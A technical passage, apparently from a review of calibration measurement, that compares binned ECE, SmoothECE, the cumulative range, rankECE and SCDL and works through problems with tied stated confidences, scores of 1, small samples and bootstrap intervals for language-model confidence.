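4. Averaged over all answers, the total saving is therefore no more than the net error over that interval, which is at most R.

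A range of 0.03 thus means that no other threshold, higher or lower, could have reduced the average loss per answer by more than 0.03. The same is true for any other pair of losses that add up to 1. For all monotone rules, Rossellini and colleagues prove that the reduction is at most twice the range, or 2R. The limit is doubled because monotone rules include those that act on low scores instead of high ones.

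The true calibration error gives a broader guarantee. It limits the loss relative to any rule based on the score, even one that sends answers scored between 0.50 and 0.55 or above 0.90 and holds back the rest. Rossellini and colleagues consider that standard unrealistic, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20 and 50 percent. In the oscillating example, a rule fitted to every stretch could reduce the loss by about 0.033 per answer at a threshold of 0.5, while a monotone rule could reduce it by at most 0.008. The range misses something important there only if someone could find and use such a fitted rule.

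Between these two guarantees, Chatterjee and Barber prove one for rules with up to M monotone pieces. The avoidable loss is at most √(rankECE + 8(M + 1)/n), where rankECE is averaged over repeated tests. The second term is large in small samples. With n = 1,000 answers and M = 1, the limit is about 0.13 even if rankECE is zero.

### What closeness to calibration guarantees

Distance from calibration, the quantity behind SmoothECE, has the opposite weakness. Rossellini and colleagues adapt an example that Błasiok and colleagues had used to argue for it. Suppose three quarters of a model's answers are right, and it scores every right answer 0.749 and every wrong one 0.751. Moving all the scores to 0.75 would make the model calibrated, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.001. But someone who acts on scores of 0.75 or more acts on all of the wrong answers and none of the right ones.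 With costs set for that threshold, the average loss is 0.375, while the reverse rule would lose nothing. The true calibration error is 0.376 and the cumulative range is 0.188, so twice the range is only just above the loss.

A defender of the distance can reply that nobody should act on the third decimal of a confidence score. Someone who rounded to two decimals would see 0.75 every time and lose 0.19 by acting on everything, and no decision made without the later decimals would do better. The guarantee then depends on how people use the scores as well as on the model.

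Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, list four properties a calibration measure should have. It should support good decisions, be easy to estimate, change little when the scores change little, and extend beyond yes-or-no outcomes. They find that no existing measure has all four. The true calibration error has only the first, while smooth calibration error has the first three. Smooth calibration error also stays within a factor of two of a version of the distance to calibration.

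Bairaktari and colleagues show that a small smooth calibration error limits the avoidable loss, provided that people adjust how they respond to the scores. The limit scales with the square root of the error, so an error of 0.01 can go with a loss on the order of 0.1. This seems to contradict Rossellini and colleagues, but Bairaktari and colleagues use a looser standard for decisions.

The distance is also harder to estimate than the label "testable" implies. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. The number of answers needed to keep the sample's distance from exceeding the true distance by more than ε is proportional to 1/ε³, so halving ε takes eight times as many answers, compared with four times for the cumulative range.

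### The limits of the threshold guarantee

Bairaktari and colleagues object that monotone rules are too small a class. They measure decisions by swap regret, which is how much a person could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another, such as betting 20 dollars whenever they had bet 10. The cumulative range limits this regret only for monotone replacements, so they argue that it captures a general upward or downward bias but not systematic over- or underconfidence. This overstates the problem, because a model that is underconfident at low scores and overconfident at high ones has one change of sign, so its range is at least half its true error.

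Extending the guarantee to all replacements weakens it in one of two ways. The first, from a 2024 result by Roth and Shi, is a factor that grows with the number of possible actions. This factor hardly matters to someone who only chooses between sending an answer and holding it back, because each action then corresponds to one interval of scores. It matters more to someone who sets a price or a bet directly from the score.

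The second is that an evaluator would have to raise the range to a power of at most 2/3 to cover every decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, whatever the number of actions. ChatGPT Pro found both this exponent and the proof, which the team then checked. The proof uses a model that correctly gives most answers a score of 0. It gives the rest a series of scores between 1/3 and 2/3, which are alternately too low and too high by 1/3. With ten such scores, each on 0.3 percent of the answers, the range is 0.001 but the true error is 0.01. The theorem formally covers only ranges below 10<sup>−100</sup>, so it describes how the worst case scales and doesn't predict the loss for a real model.

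Raising the range to this power also makes the estimate converge more slowly. Its error then shrinks no faster than the inverse cube root of the sample size, the rate for binned ECE. The table gives Bairaktari and colleagues' comparison, with the true calibration error added. The last column shows how fast the noise shrinks for a perfectly calibrated model, ignoring constants.

| Measure | Decisions covered | Noise with n answers |
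|---|---|---|
| True calibration error | All | Does not shrink without assumptions |
| Cumulative range | Monotone changes only | 1/√n |
| Binned ECE, SmoothECE | All, if people round or blur the scores first | 1/∛n |
| Smooth calibration error | None | 1/√n |
| Its square root | All, if people adjust their response | 1/∜n |
| SCDL | All, if people round the scores first | (log n)/√n |

With ordinary binned ECE, if a person rounds each score down to the edge of its bin before deciding, their regret for any decision is at most twice the calibration error of the rounded scores. The rate in the table requires the number of bins to grow with the cube root of n.

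The last row is Bairaktari and colleagues' own proposal, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL). SCDL assumes that people round scores, because it has been proved that no testable measure can also protect people who rely on every digit of a score. If all the scores in a sample are different, each score can be matched to its own outcome in hindsight, so even a perfectly calibrated model appears to cause regret.

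1. Choose a number m and round each score at random to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m, with chances that keep the average score unchanged.
2. For each rounded score j/m, find its share of the answers, π<sub>j</sub>, and its frequency of right answers, q<sub>j</sub>.
3. For each possible threshold, add up how far the frequencies fall on the wrong side of it, and take the largest total:

$$\text{SCDL}_m = \max_i \Big[\sum_{j\le i}\pi_j\Big(q_j-\tfrac{i+1}{m}\Big)_+ + \sum_{j>i}\pi_j\Big(\tfrac{i}{m}-q_j\Big)_+\Big]$$

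4. Repeat for m = 2, 4, 8 and so on. For each m, take the larger of SCDL<sub>m</sub> and 1/m. The smallest of these values is SCDL.

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If a person rounds scores in the same way and then acts on them, their expected regret is at most four times SCDL in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. Bairaktari and colleagues also prove that no measure with such a guarantee can have noise that shrinks faster than 1/√n, so SCDL is close to the best possible. It achieves this by using bins again, although the data determine their width, much as they determine the bandwidth of SmoothECE.

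Their experiments only partly support the theory. They compared the measures with the actual regret of 200 simulated models at a threshold of 0.35. For ordinary logistic models, the cumulative range, binned ECE and SCDL all tracked the regret closely, but smooth calibration error did not. When they reversed each model's scores, binned ECE still tracked the regret closely and SCDL tracked it moderately. The range no longer tracked it, though it remained an upper limit on the regret. Reversing the scores is an extreme test, since checking a model's accuracy by score would immediately reveal the fault. SCDL estimates usually varied least between samples, but SCDL values were also smaller. In one setting, SCDL had an average of 0.080 and a standard deviation of 0.014, while the range had an average of 0.110 and a standard deviation of 0.016, so the range was slightly more precise relative to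 its size.

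## Repeated scores: what happens when models use only a few confidence values

The impossibility results for the true calibration error apply to models whose scores can fall anywhere in some interval. But language models that state their confidence as a number mostly choose from a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100 on each of about 3,100 questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The three most common values made up 78 to 92 percent of each model's replies, and each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values.

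Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68 percent of the questions and was right on 79 percent of those. These answers alone contribute about 0.14 (0.68 × 0.21) to the model's ECE, which averaged 0.15. GPT-5.2 most often gave a confidence of 95, on 42 percent of the questions, and was right on 85 percent of those.

Changing the scale reduces rounding but doesn't eliminate it. When Dai and Wang asked for a number between 0 and 73, 71 to 83 percent of replies were still multiples of five, compared with 89 to 97 percent on the usual scale. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found similar crowding in five small Qwen2.5 models, where 13,121 of 15,000 stated confidences were 90 or higher.

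Scores that measure agreement between repeated answers also take only a few values. If an evaluator draws ten samples and the score is the fraction that match a separately chosen answer, it can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. These eleven values are the edges of ten equal-width bins. If the score is instead the fraction of samples that give the most common answer, it can't be 0, so only ten values are possible.

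### Which bin owns the edge

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.90 to 50 answers, 40 of which are right, and a score of 0.95 to another 50, all of which are right. The model is overconfident by 10 percentage points on the first group and underconfident by 5 on the second. With ten equal-width bins, 0.90 lies on the boundary between two bins.

If each bin includes its upper edge, the two groups fall in different bins, and the binned ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. If each bin includes its lower edge, both groups fall in the top bin, where the average score is 0.925 and the accuracy is 0.90, so the binned ECE is 0.025. The edge rule changes the binned ECE by a factor of three, even though the answers and the number of bins are the same.

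Tygert defines bins that include their upper edge, while Chatterjee and Barber define bins that include their lower edge. When scores rarely repeat, the choice makes little difference because almost no scores fall exactly on an edge.

Rounding error can also put a score in the wrong bin. Most programming languages store 0.1 only approximately, so 7 × 0.1 comes out slightly larger than 0.7. If software computes bin edges by multiplying 0.1 and assigns edge values to the upper bin, a confidence of 70 percent goes into the lower bin instead, while 80 percent correctly goes into the upper one.

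The number of bins determines which of the commonest replies an evaluator pools:

| Equal-width bins | Bins include their upper edge | Bins include their lower edge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 separate, 95 with 100 | 90, 95 and 100 together |
| 15 | 90 separate, 95 with 100 | 90 separate, 95 with 100 |
| 20 | All three separate | 90 separate, 95 with 100 |

For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, Dai and Wang report an ECE of 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. They describe the change from 10 to 20 bins as up to about 13 percent, but by these figures it is 24 percent. They attribute much of the instability to empty or nearly empty bins. But empty bins add nothing to ECE, and sparse ones add little when it is computed from absolute differences. A more likely cause is that changing the number of bins changes which round confidence values are grouped together, as in the table.

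Dai and Wang recommend asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20, which lowered GPT-5.2's average ECE from 0.08 to 0.05. This scale doesn't solve the problem of scores falling on bin edges, because its 21 possible scores are all multiples of 0.05 when converted to the range 0 to 1. With twenty equal-width bins, every score falls on an edge, and with ten bins, every second score does.

Equal-mass bins have a different problem: more answers can share a score than fit in one bin. Kong and colleagues sort the answers and cut the list into groups whose sizes differ by at most one, which spreads a very common score over several bins. If 100 answers all have a score of 0.9 and 90 of them are right, their net error is zero. But splitting them into five bins of 20 gives a binned ECE of about 0.05 on average if their order is random, and 0.16 if the file lists all the right answers first.

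Other software places bin edges at score quantiles and drops duplicate edges. Equal scores then stay together, but fewer bins remain, and more errors can cancel inside them. The two procedures can therefore move ECE in opposite directions. On MMLU, Dai and Wang found that switching from ten equal-width to ten equal-mass bins lowered GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.082 to 0.051 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.115 to 0.078. On the 0-to-20 scale, the same switch changed each model's ECE by less than 0.01.

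The cumulative difference plot has no bin edges. In the example with scores of 0.90 and 0.95, its value is −0.05 after the first group and −0.025 after the second, so the cumulative range is 0.05 whichever convention the evaluator uses. This result depends on reading the plot only at the end of each group.

### The order of tied answers

Suppose ten answers all have a score of 0.9 and nine are right. Accuracy equals confidence, so the net error is zero. But if the evaluator adds the answers one at a time, each right answer raises the plot by 0.01 and the wrong one lowers it by 0.09. The cumulative range is then 0.09, wherever the wrong answer comes in the list. The cumulative maximum ranges from 0.05 to 0.09, depending on where the wrong answer comes.

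With seven right answers, the range also depends on the order of the answers. The plot always ends at −0.20. If the three wrong answers come first, it drops to −0.27 before rising to its end point, so the range is 0.27. If one wrong answer comes first, one in the middle and one last, the plot stays between zero and −0.20, so the range is 0.20.

File order is a poor way to break ties between equal scores, because files often list questions by subject or difficulty. Tygert therefore recommended ordering tied answers at random. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues did this for their ImageNet results by randomly changing each score by about one part in 100 million, which makes every score unique. Two evaluators who do this will get slightly different results unless they use the same random seed.

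Random ordering also inflates the range. For a large group of m tied answers with a net error of zero, out of n in total, the plot's wandering within the group gives a range of about

$$\frac{1.25\sqrt{m\,s(1-s)}}{n}$$

where s is the shared score. If all 500 answers in a test have a score of 0.95, this is 0.012. That is small beside the errors of most language models, but it would matter when comparing two well-calibrated ones.

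Tygert (2022), in *Ties in ranking scores can be treated as weighted samples*, offers a remedy without randomness. The evaluator replaces all the answers at one score with a single point, whose outcome is their average and whose weight is their number. If m<sub>j</sub> answers have the score s<sub>j</sub> and an accuracy of a<sub>j</sub>, the height of the plot after the k-th distinct score is

$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j\,(a_j - s_j)$$

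These heights equal those of the one-by-one plot at the end of each tied group, regardless of the order within the group. The new plot joins them with straight lines. Its range cannot exceed that of the one-by-one plot, because its highest and lowest points come from a subset of that plot's points. The range is now zero for the ten answers with nine right and 0.20 for the ten with seven right.

Tygert presents merging as an alternative to random ordering, not an improvement, because the merged plot no longer shows every individual answer. For summary statistics, though, merging seems clearly better, because the order of answers with identical scores contains no information about calibration and so shouldn't affect a measure of it.

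Merging affects the P-values because Tygert's formulas assume that each score's share of the total variance shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. If a model uses one value for 40 percent of its answers, merging turns those answers into one large step, whose share doesn't shrink as the evaluator adds questions. Tygert says the P-values remain valid for merged data under the same conditions, but stated confidences typically don't meet those conditions.

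The size of the distortion is easy to calculate if every distinct value contributes the same variance. The table gives the plot's average range for a perfectly calibrated model in large samples, measured in standard deviations of the plot's end point.

| Distinct values | Average range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 1.32 |
| 28 | 1.39 |
| No ties | 1.60 |

If one value supplies nearly all the variance, the average is close to 0.80 no matter how many values there are. The standard P-values are therefore too high for merged data, so a test based on them will miss some real miscalibration. With only one value, a range of 2 standard deviations should have a P-value of about 0.05, but the standard formula gives 0.18.

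Random ordering avoids this problem because each answer stays a separate small step. An evaluator who merges ties can get a valid P-value by simulating outcomes from the scores, as with small samples, and reading each simulated plot only at the distinct scores.

### Scores of exactly 1

A score of 1 means that the answer cannot be wrong. A perfectly calibrated model that gives this score to 661 answers must get all 661 right, so a single mistake among them proves that a model isn't perfectly calibrated.

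The usual formulas divide the plot's movement by a standard deviation that depends on the sum of S(1 − S), and scores of 0 or 1 add nothing to that sum. If every score is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is zero and the division is impossible. If only some are, the result can be badly misleading. Suppose a model gives 990 answers a score of 1 and gets one of them wrong, and gives ten answers a score of 0.9 and gets nine right. The merged plot has a range of 0.001. All the variance comes from the ten answers at 0.9, so the standard deviation is 0.00095 and the range is only 1.05 standard deviations. The standard P-value is about 0.9, even though a perfectly calibrated model would never get an answer with a score of 1 wrong.

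A simulation handles this correctly if the evaluator also checks the answers with a score of 1 separately. In the simulated data, all of these answers are right, so if any of the real ones is wrong, the model is not perfectly calibrated and no P-value is needed to show it.

A stated confidence of 100 percent may not mean certainty, because a model that can state only whole numbers might use 100 for any confidence above 99.5 percent. If the evaluator replaces 1 with 0.995, a calibrated model would make about five mistakes in 990 answers, so one mistake would no longer be evidence of overconfidence. Dai and Wang defined 100 in their prompt as absolute certainty, which favours taking it literally. The choice makes no practical difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose 79 percent accuracy is far below both 99.5 and 100.

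Measures of the size of miscalibration are much less sensitive to this problem than tests are. Lowering scores of 1 to 0.995 changes the binned ECE or the cumulative range by at most 0.005. Methods that use log-odds are an exception, because the log-odds of 1 are infinite. One version of SmoothECE uses log-odds, so an evaluator has to lower scores of 1 slightly before using it, and should report by how much.

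### Kernels, isotonic regression and rankECE

Kernel smoothing avoids the problems with edges and ties because it has no bin edges and gives answers with the same score the same weight, whatever their order. But it mixes neighbouring scores. In the example with 50 answers at 0.90 and 50 at 0.95, SmoothECE is about 0.04. Its bandwidth is nearly as wide as the distance between the two scores, so part of the overconfidence at 0.90 cancels the underconfidence at 0.95. There is little reason to accept this cancellation when each score already has 50 answers.

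Isotonic regression works well with ties as long as the software merges them first, as CORP does. If the software instead starts with one block for each answer, the result can depend on the order of the tied answers. In the earlier example, ten answers have a score of 0.9 and nine are right. If the wrong answer comes first, the outcomes already rise from 0 to 1, so the algorithm fits a frequency of 0 to that answer and 1 to the other nine, even though all ten have the same score. The average distance between scores and fitted frequencies is then 0.18. If the wrong answer comes last, the algorithm pools all ten into a frequency of 0.9, and the distance is zero.

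Even with ties merged, isotonic regression pools two confidence values whenever the lower one has the higher accuracy. For stated confidences, this can hide a fault that users would want to know about. If a model is right more often at a stated confidence of 90 than at 95, the fitted steps would show the same frequency for both.

For rankECE, Chatterjee and Barber give two ways of handling ties. The evaluator can order tied answers at random, or take the average of rankECE over all possible orders, which has a simple formula. Let d<sub>j</sub> be the accuracy minus the score at the j-th distinct value. The formula can then take the form

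$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_j (m_j-1)\left(d_j^2-\frac{a_j(1-a_j)}{m_j-1}\right)+\sum_j d_j\,d_{j+1}\right]$$

with no contribution to the first sum from values that occur only once. The expression in the inner brackets is the squared gap at one value minus the noise correction that Kumar and colleagues apply to bins. The second sum multiplies the gaps of neighbouring values and is tiny when there are many answers and few values. On heavily tied scores, rankECE is therefore almost the same as the noise-corrected squared error with one bin for each value. In the example with scores of 0.90 and 0.95, the two are 0.0045 and 0.0046.

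Chatterjee and Barber prove that the main guarantees still hold when scores are tied. The average of rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and with at least four answers it is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model. However, scores of 1 make rankECE a weaker test. A right answer with a score of 1 has a difference of zero, so any product that includes it is zero. In the example with 990 certain answers, the single mistake would have almost no effect on rankECE. The large-sample test also divides by a quantity based on S²(1 − S)², which is zero when all the scores are 0 or 1. A second test, valid in small samples, avoids this division.

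### One group for each value

If a model uses only a few scores, the evaluator can group answers by exact score, compare each group's accuracy with its score, and compute a confidence interval for that accuracy. This doesn't require a bandwidth, sorting, or any assumption about how accuracy changes from one score to the next. The true calibration error is defined by how often answers are right at each exact score, which the evaluator can measure directly in this case. The theorem that no estimator works for every model doesn't apply, because it assumes that the scores fill an interval.

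The usual formula for the interval gives a width of zero when every answer is right. The Wilson interval avoids this and always stays between 0 and 1. It contains every true frequency that would make the observed accuracy unsurprising. For the 50 answers at 0.90, of which 40 were right, it runs from 0.67 to 0.89, so the model is probably overconfident there. For the 50 answers at 0.95, all of which were right, it runs from 0.93 to 1. This range includes 0.95, so the apparent underconfidence could be due to chance. An evaluator could not have drawn either conclusion from the two binned errors or the cumulative range.

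Dai and Wang's figures for 1,000 MMLU questions allow the same calculation for each model's most common reply. The last column is that reply's share of the answers multiplied by its gap.

| Model | Commonest reply | Answers | Accuracy | 95 percent interval | Error from this reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 408 | 0.89 | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.024 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 339 | 0.83 | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.024 |
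| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 495 | 0.87 | 0.84 to 0.90 | 0.040 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 372 | 0.80 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.037 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 661 | 0.83 | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.112 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 534 | 0.75 | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.134 |

All six intervals lie below the stated confidence, so every model is overconfident when it gives its most common confidence value. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-30B, this one value accounts for about four fifths of the published ECE on these questions (0.14 and 0.16). An evaluator can see what is wrong with those two models from this table, without smoothing, a cumulative plot or a recalibration map. For GPT-5.2, the most common value accounts for only about a third of the ECE of 0.07, and the rest comes from other values.

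Summing the last column over all of a model's confidence values gives the binned ECE with one bin per value. This is 0.075 in the example with scores of 0.90 and 0.95.

This approach works poorly for rarely used values. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 used 23 different values, and the three most common covered 83 percent of the answers. The other 20 values shared 168 answers, or about eight each. If six out of eight answers are right, the Wilson interval runs from 0.41 to 0.93, which includes almost any confidence a model is likely to state. Also, even if the model were perfectly calibrated, about one of the 23 intervals at the 95 percent level would exclude the stated confidence by chance.

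The rare values also add a lot of noise to the single figure. If S(1 − S) averages 0.16 for the 20 rare values and 0.05 for the three common ones, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected error of about 0.027, with roughly two thirds of it coming from the 17 percent of answers with rare values.

The evaluator can merge neighbouring rare confidence values until each group has enough answers. This means choosing bins again, but only for a small part of the data. The choice has little effect if the evaluator fixes the minimum group size in advance and never splits or merges the common values.

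A cumulative plot read at the distinct scores pools the rare values without requiring the evaluator to choose how to group them. Suppose the three common values are well calibrated and the 20 rare ones lie below them, each overconfident by 15 percentage points. If each rare value had its own interval, hardly any of the 20 intervals would show the overconfidence. On the plot, the errors add up to a fall of 0.025 over the 168 answers, which is about three standard deviations of the end point. An evaluator can therefore use intervals for the common values and the cumulative range for the rest.

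Grouping by value fails when scores rarely repeat, as with most token probabilities. Each answer is then its own group, and the result is the largest possible binned ECE, which is 0.365 for the ten answers in the first worked example. Averaging a model's stated confidence over several prompts can have a similar effect, because it turns a few round numbers into many values with only a few answers each. Temperature scaling applied to the stated confidence itself doesn't cause this problem, because answers with the same score all get the same new score.

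## Small and skewed samples

When scores rarely repeat, an evaluator cannot check each value separately, and the noise floor, which is the average error measured for a perfectly calibrated model, limits how small an error a test can detect. For the cumulative range, the floor is about 1.60√(v/n), where n is the number of answers and v is the mean of S(1 − S) over the scores S. For binned ECE with M equal-mass bins, it is about 0.80√(Mv/n), which is √M/2 times as high. The two floors are equal with four bins, and the binned floor is almost twice as high with 15. The table uses v = 0.1, which corresponds to scores around 0.89.

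| Answers | Cumulative range | ECE with 15 equal-mass bins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.051 | 0.098 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

The figures for 100 answers are rough because a walk of 100 steps has fewer chances to reach an extreme than the formula assumes, and six or seven answers per bin are too few for a normal approximation. If all the scores are close to 0.887, an exact calculation gives about 0.047 for the range and 0.101 for the bins.

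The P-values for the cumulative measures are also least reliable with 100 answers, where they were too conservative in Tygert's simulations. The simulations included scores crowded towards 0 or 1, but the skew was mild. The scores crowded towards 1 averaged only about 0.67, and S(1 − S) averaged 0.17. For a very confident model, with S(1 − S) averaging 0.03, it takes more than 500 answers to accumulate as much variance as 100 answers did in that simulation.

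### A lower floor and a weaker signal

A lower noise floor makes a test more sensitive only if the signal doesn't shrink as well. With 1,000 answers and v = 0.1, a perfectly calibrated model's range would exceed about 0.025 in 5 percent of tests, and its 15-bin ECE would exceed about 0.041 equally often. If a model is overconfident by 3 percentage points at every score, its range exceeds 0.025 in about 80 percent of tests, and its binned ECE exceeds 0.041 in about 40 percent.

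The advantage disappears if the model is underconfident by 5 points on the lower-scoring half of its answers and overconfident by 5 points on the other half. The true error is 0.05, but the opposite errors cancel, which halves the population range to 0.025. Both tests detect the miscalibration about nine times in ten.

rankECE, which multiplies the errors of neighbouring answers, needs large errors in small samples. Chatterjee and Barber tested it on 100 answers with scores piled up near 0 and 1, and it kept false alarms to the intended 5 percent. They offer two versions of the test. With S(1 − S) at 0.1 and 100 answers, the large-sample version requires a squared error above 0.016, or about 13 percentage points after taking the square root. The version with a guarantee at every sample size requires about 25 points.

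*The Confidence Trap* (2026) uses WinoBias, a set of sentences that tests for gender bias, to measure the effect of sample size for a language model. It draws 100 random subsets of each size from 771 sentences.

| Sentences | Average ECE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
| 150 | 0.243 | 0.018 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 |

The average falls only slightly, because noise adds little to an error this large. The last standard deviation is too low, because subsets of 500 drawn from the same 771 sentences overlap heavily. It would be about 0.013 if each subset contained new sentences.

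### When most scores are close to 1

Modern classifiers and language models often give most of their answers scores near 1. Suppose 950 of 1,000 scores are spread evenly between 0.95 and 1, and the other 50 are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.95.

With ten equal-width bins, about 956 answers fall in the top bin and about 11 in each of the other four occupied bins. If the model is right 97.5 percent of the time at every score between 0.95 and 1, where most of the answers lie, it is underconfident at 0.95 and overconfident at 1. The average gap between score and accuracy in that range is 1.25 percentage points, but almost all of it cancels inside the top bin, which averages the underconfident and overconfident answers together.

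Ten equal-mass bins show the crowded end of the score range in detail but blur the sparse end. The lowest bin holds all 50 of the sparse answers and another 50 with scores just above 0.95. If the sparse answers are overconfident by 20 points and the others are calibrated, the bin has a gap of 10 points. Its contribution to the ECE is still correct, at 0.01, because there is no underconfidence in the bin to offset the overconfidence. But the reliability diagram combines everything from 0.5 to 0.95 into one point at a score of about 0.84.

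A single kernel bandwidth can be too narrow where answers are sparse and too wide where they are crowded. With a bandwidth of 0.02, the smoothed frequency at 0.7 is based on the equivalent of about eight answers, so its standard error is about 16 percentage points. Most of the answers are near 1, where the same bandwidth covers two fifths of the crowded range and there is a downward bias at the boundary. The log-odds version of SmoothECE gives more detail near 1.

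Skew does not distort the cumulative range itself, but it makes the plot harder to read. The choice of horizontal axis determines how much space each group of answers gets:

| Horizontal axis | 50 answers from 0.5 to 0.95 | 950 answers from 0.95 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers counted | 5% | 95% |
| Score, starting at 0.5 | 90% | 10% |
| Running total of S(1 − S) | 28% | 72% |

Plotting against the share of answers squeezes the sparse region into a thin strip at the left, while plotting against the score squeezes nearly all the data into a thin strip at the right. Plotting against the running total of S(1 − S), as Sadatsafavi and Petkau do, is a reasonable compromise for skewed scores, although the slope no longer equals the calibration gap.

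Changing the axis or the bins does not give a rare error more weight. A gap of 0.5 on 1 percent of the answers adds at most 0.005 to the true absolute error, and the same limit applies to the population versions of binned ECE and the cumulative range. This is below the range's noise floor, which is about 0.009 in this example. If ten answers have scores near 0.9 and only four are right, the range might hardly change, even though a calibrated model would do that badly on those ten answers only about once in 7,000 tests. The root-mean-square error is more sensitive, since this gap alone would make it 0.05. An evaluator who cares about low-scoring answers should therefore test them separately, with a cut-off chosen before seeing the outcomes.

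### Low calibration error without useful confidence

Skewed scores can also make a model look better than it is. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE. A model that is right 96 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated if it always gives a score of 0.96.

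*JUCAL* (2026) points out that ECE isn't a proper scoring rule, so a model can minimise it without giving informative probabilities. In its experiments on combining several models, a method that recalibrated each model before averaging them ranked second overall on the other metrics but was among the worst on ECE.

Ghosh and colleagues compared three sources of confidence in small Qwen2.5 models, using the same 842 items drawn from ten combinations of model and task. Verbal confidence came from five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". A probe, a simple classifier, estimated confidence from the model's internal state before it answered. Agreement measured how consistent ten sampled answers were. The models answered 28 percent of the items correctly.

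| Confidence source | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so a higher value means the scores better separate right answers from wrong ones. Verbal confidence has the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score, while agreement has the highest ECE but the best Brier score. After recalibration, verbal confidence stayed close to the overall accuracy and never exceeded 0.5 in nine of the ten combinations. Giving every item a score of 0.28, the overall accuracy, would have produced an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.202.

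The difference in ECE between verbal confidence and the probe is weak evidence that one is better calibrated than the other. It grows from 0.001 with 10 bins to 0.013 with 15, and a perfectly calibrated source could easily have a ten-bin ECE of 0.03 on 842 items. The higher ECE for agreement is harder to attribute to noise.

A model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence has a cumulative range of zero as well as a binned calibration error of zero. Replacing bins with a cumulative measure therefore would not show that the model's confidence fails to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Evaluators need to report a measure of discrimination or a proper scoring rule alongside any calibration error.

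### Simulating a perfectly calibrated model

Formulas for the noise floor become unreliable when samples are small, scores are skewed or bins are uneven. An evaluator can instead estimate it by simulating outcomes from the scores many times. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) describes a version called consistency resampling, which Bröcker and Smith introduced in 2007. The evaluator draws n of the model's scores at random, with replacement, before simulating each set of outcomes. The evaluator must then calculate the calibration measure for each set with the same rules for bins and ties as for the real data. The average of the simulated values is the noise floor, and the share of them at least as large as the real value is the P-value. With 1,000 repetitions, a P-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007.

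Tygert keeps the scores fixed instead of drawing them at random. This tests whether the outcomes fit these particular scores, whereas resampling the scores also accounts for variation in which questions were chosen. Fixed scores are usually better for testing calibration, because a few low scores can contribute much of the noise and a resample may include too many or too few of them.

The same simulated data can provide a consistency band for a reliability diagram, as in CORP and in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021). Such a band applies to one score at a time, so a calibrated model's curve will often leave it somewhere, and a brief excursion does not prove miscalibration.

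### Why the bootstrap inflates small errors

Consistency resampling shows how much error a calibrated model would appear to have, but it doesn't give a confidence interval for the error of a miscalibrated one. Many researchers get that interval from the ordinary bootstrap. They draw answers with replacement, keep each score with its real outcome, and recompute the measure.

Bootstrapping counts the noise twice. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, and chance alone gives each bin a difference between accuracy and average score with variance s². Resampling keeps that difference and adds new noise with about the same variance. Across samples, the resampled differences have a variance of about 2s², so the average bootstrapped ECE is about √2 times the noise floor. For 1,000 answers, 15 equal-mass bins and v = 0.1, the original estimate averages 0.031 and the bootstrapped ones average 0.044.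 A typical 95 percent interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.06, with the original estimate near the bottom and the true error of zero far outside. The cumulative range, which uses no bins, grows by the same factor for a calibrated model.

Ghosh and colleagues published intervals with this lopsided shape for a larger set of items. The probe's ECE was 0.037 (interval 0.031 to 0.058), and verbal confidence had an ECE of 0.036 (interval 0.024 to 0.061).

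The inflation mostly disappears when the gap in each bin is much larger than the noise. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) found in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* that bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should in finite samples, especially when the calibration error is small.

They build an interval from the squared binned error after subtracting noise. This is difficult because the estimate behaves differently for calibrated and miscalibrated models, just as the square of a sample average varies on a scale of 1/n if the true average is zero and 1/√n otherwise. Their method uses the 1/√n scale for the main interval and the 1/n scale to decide whether to include zero. It also adjusts the lower end so that the interval never covers negative values.

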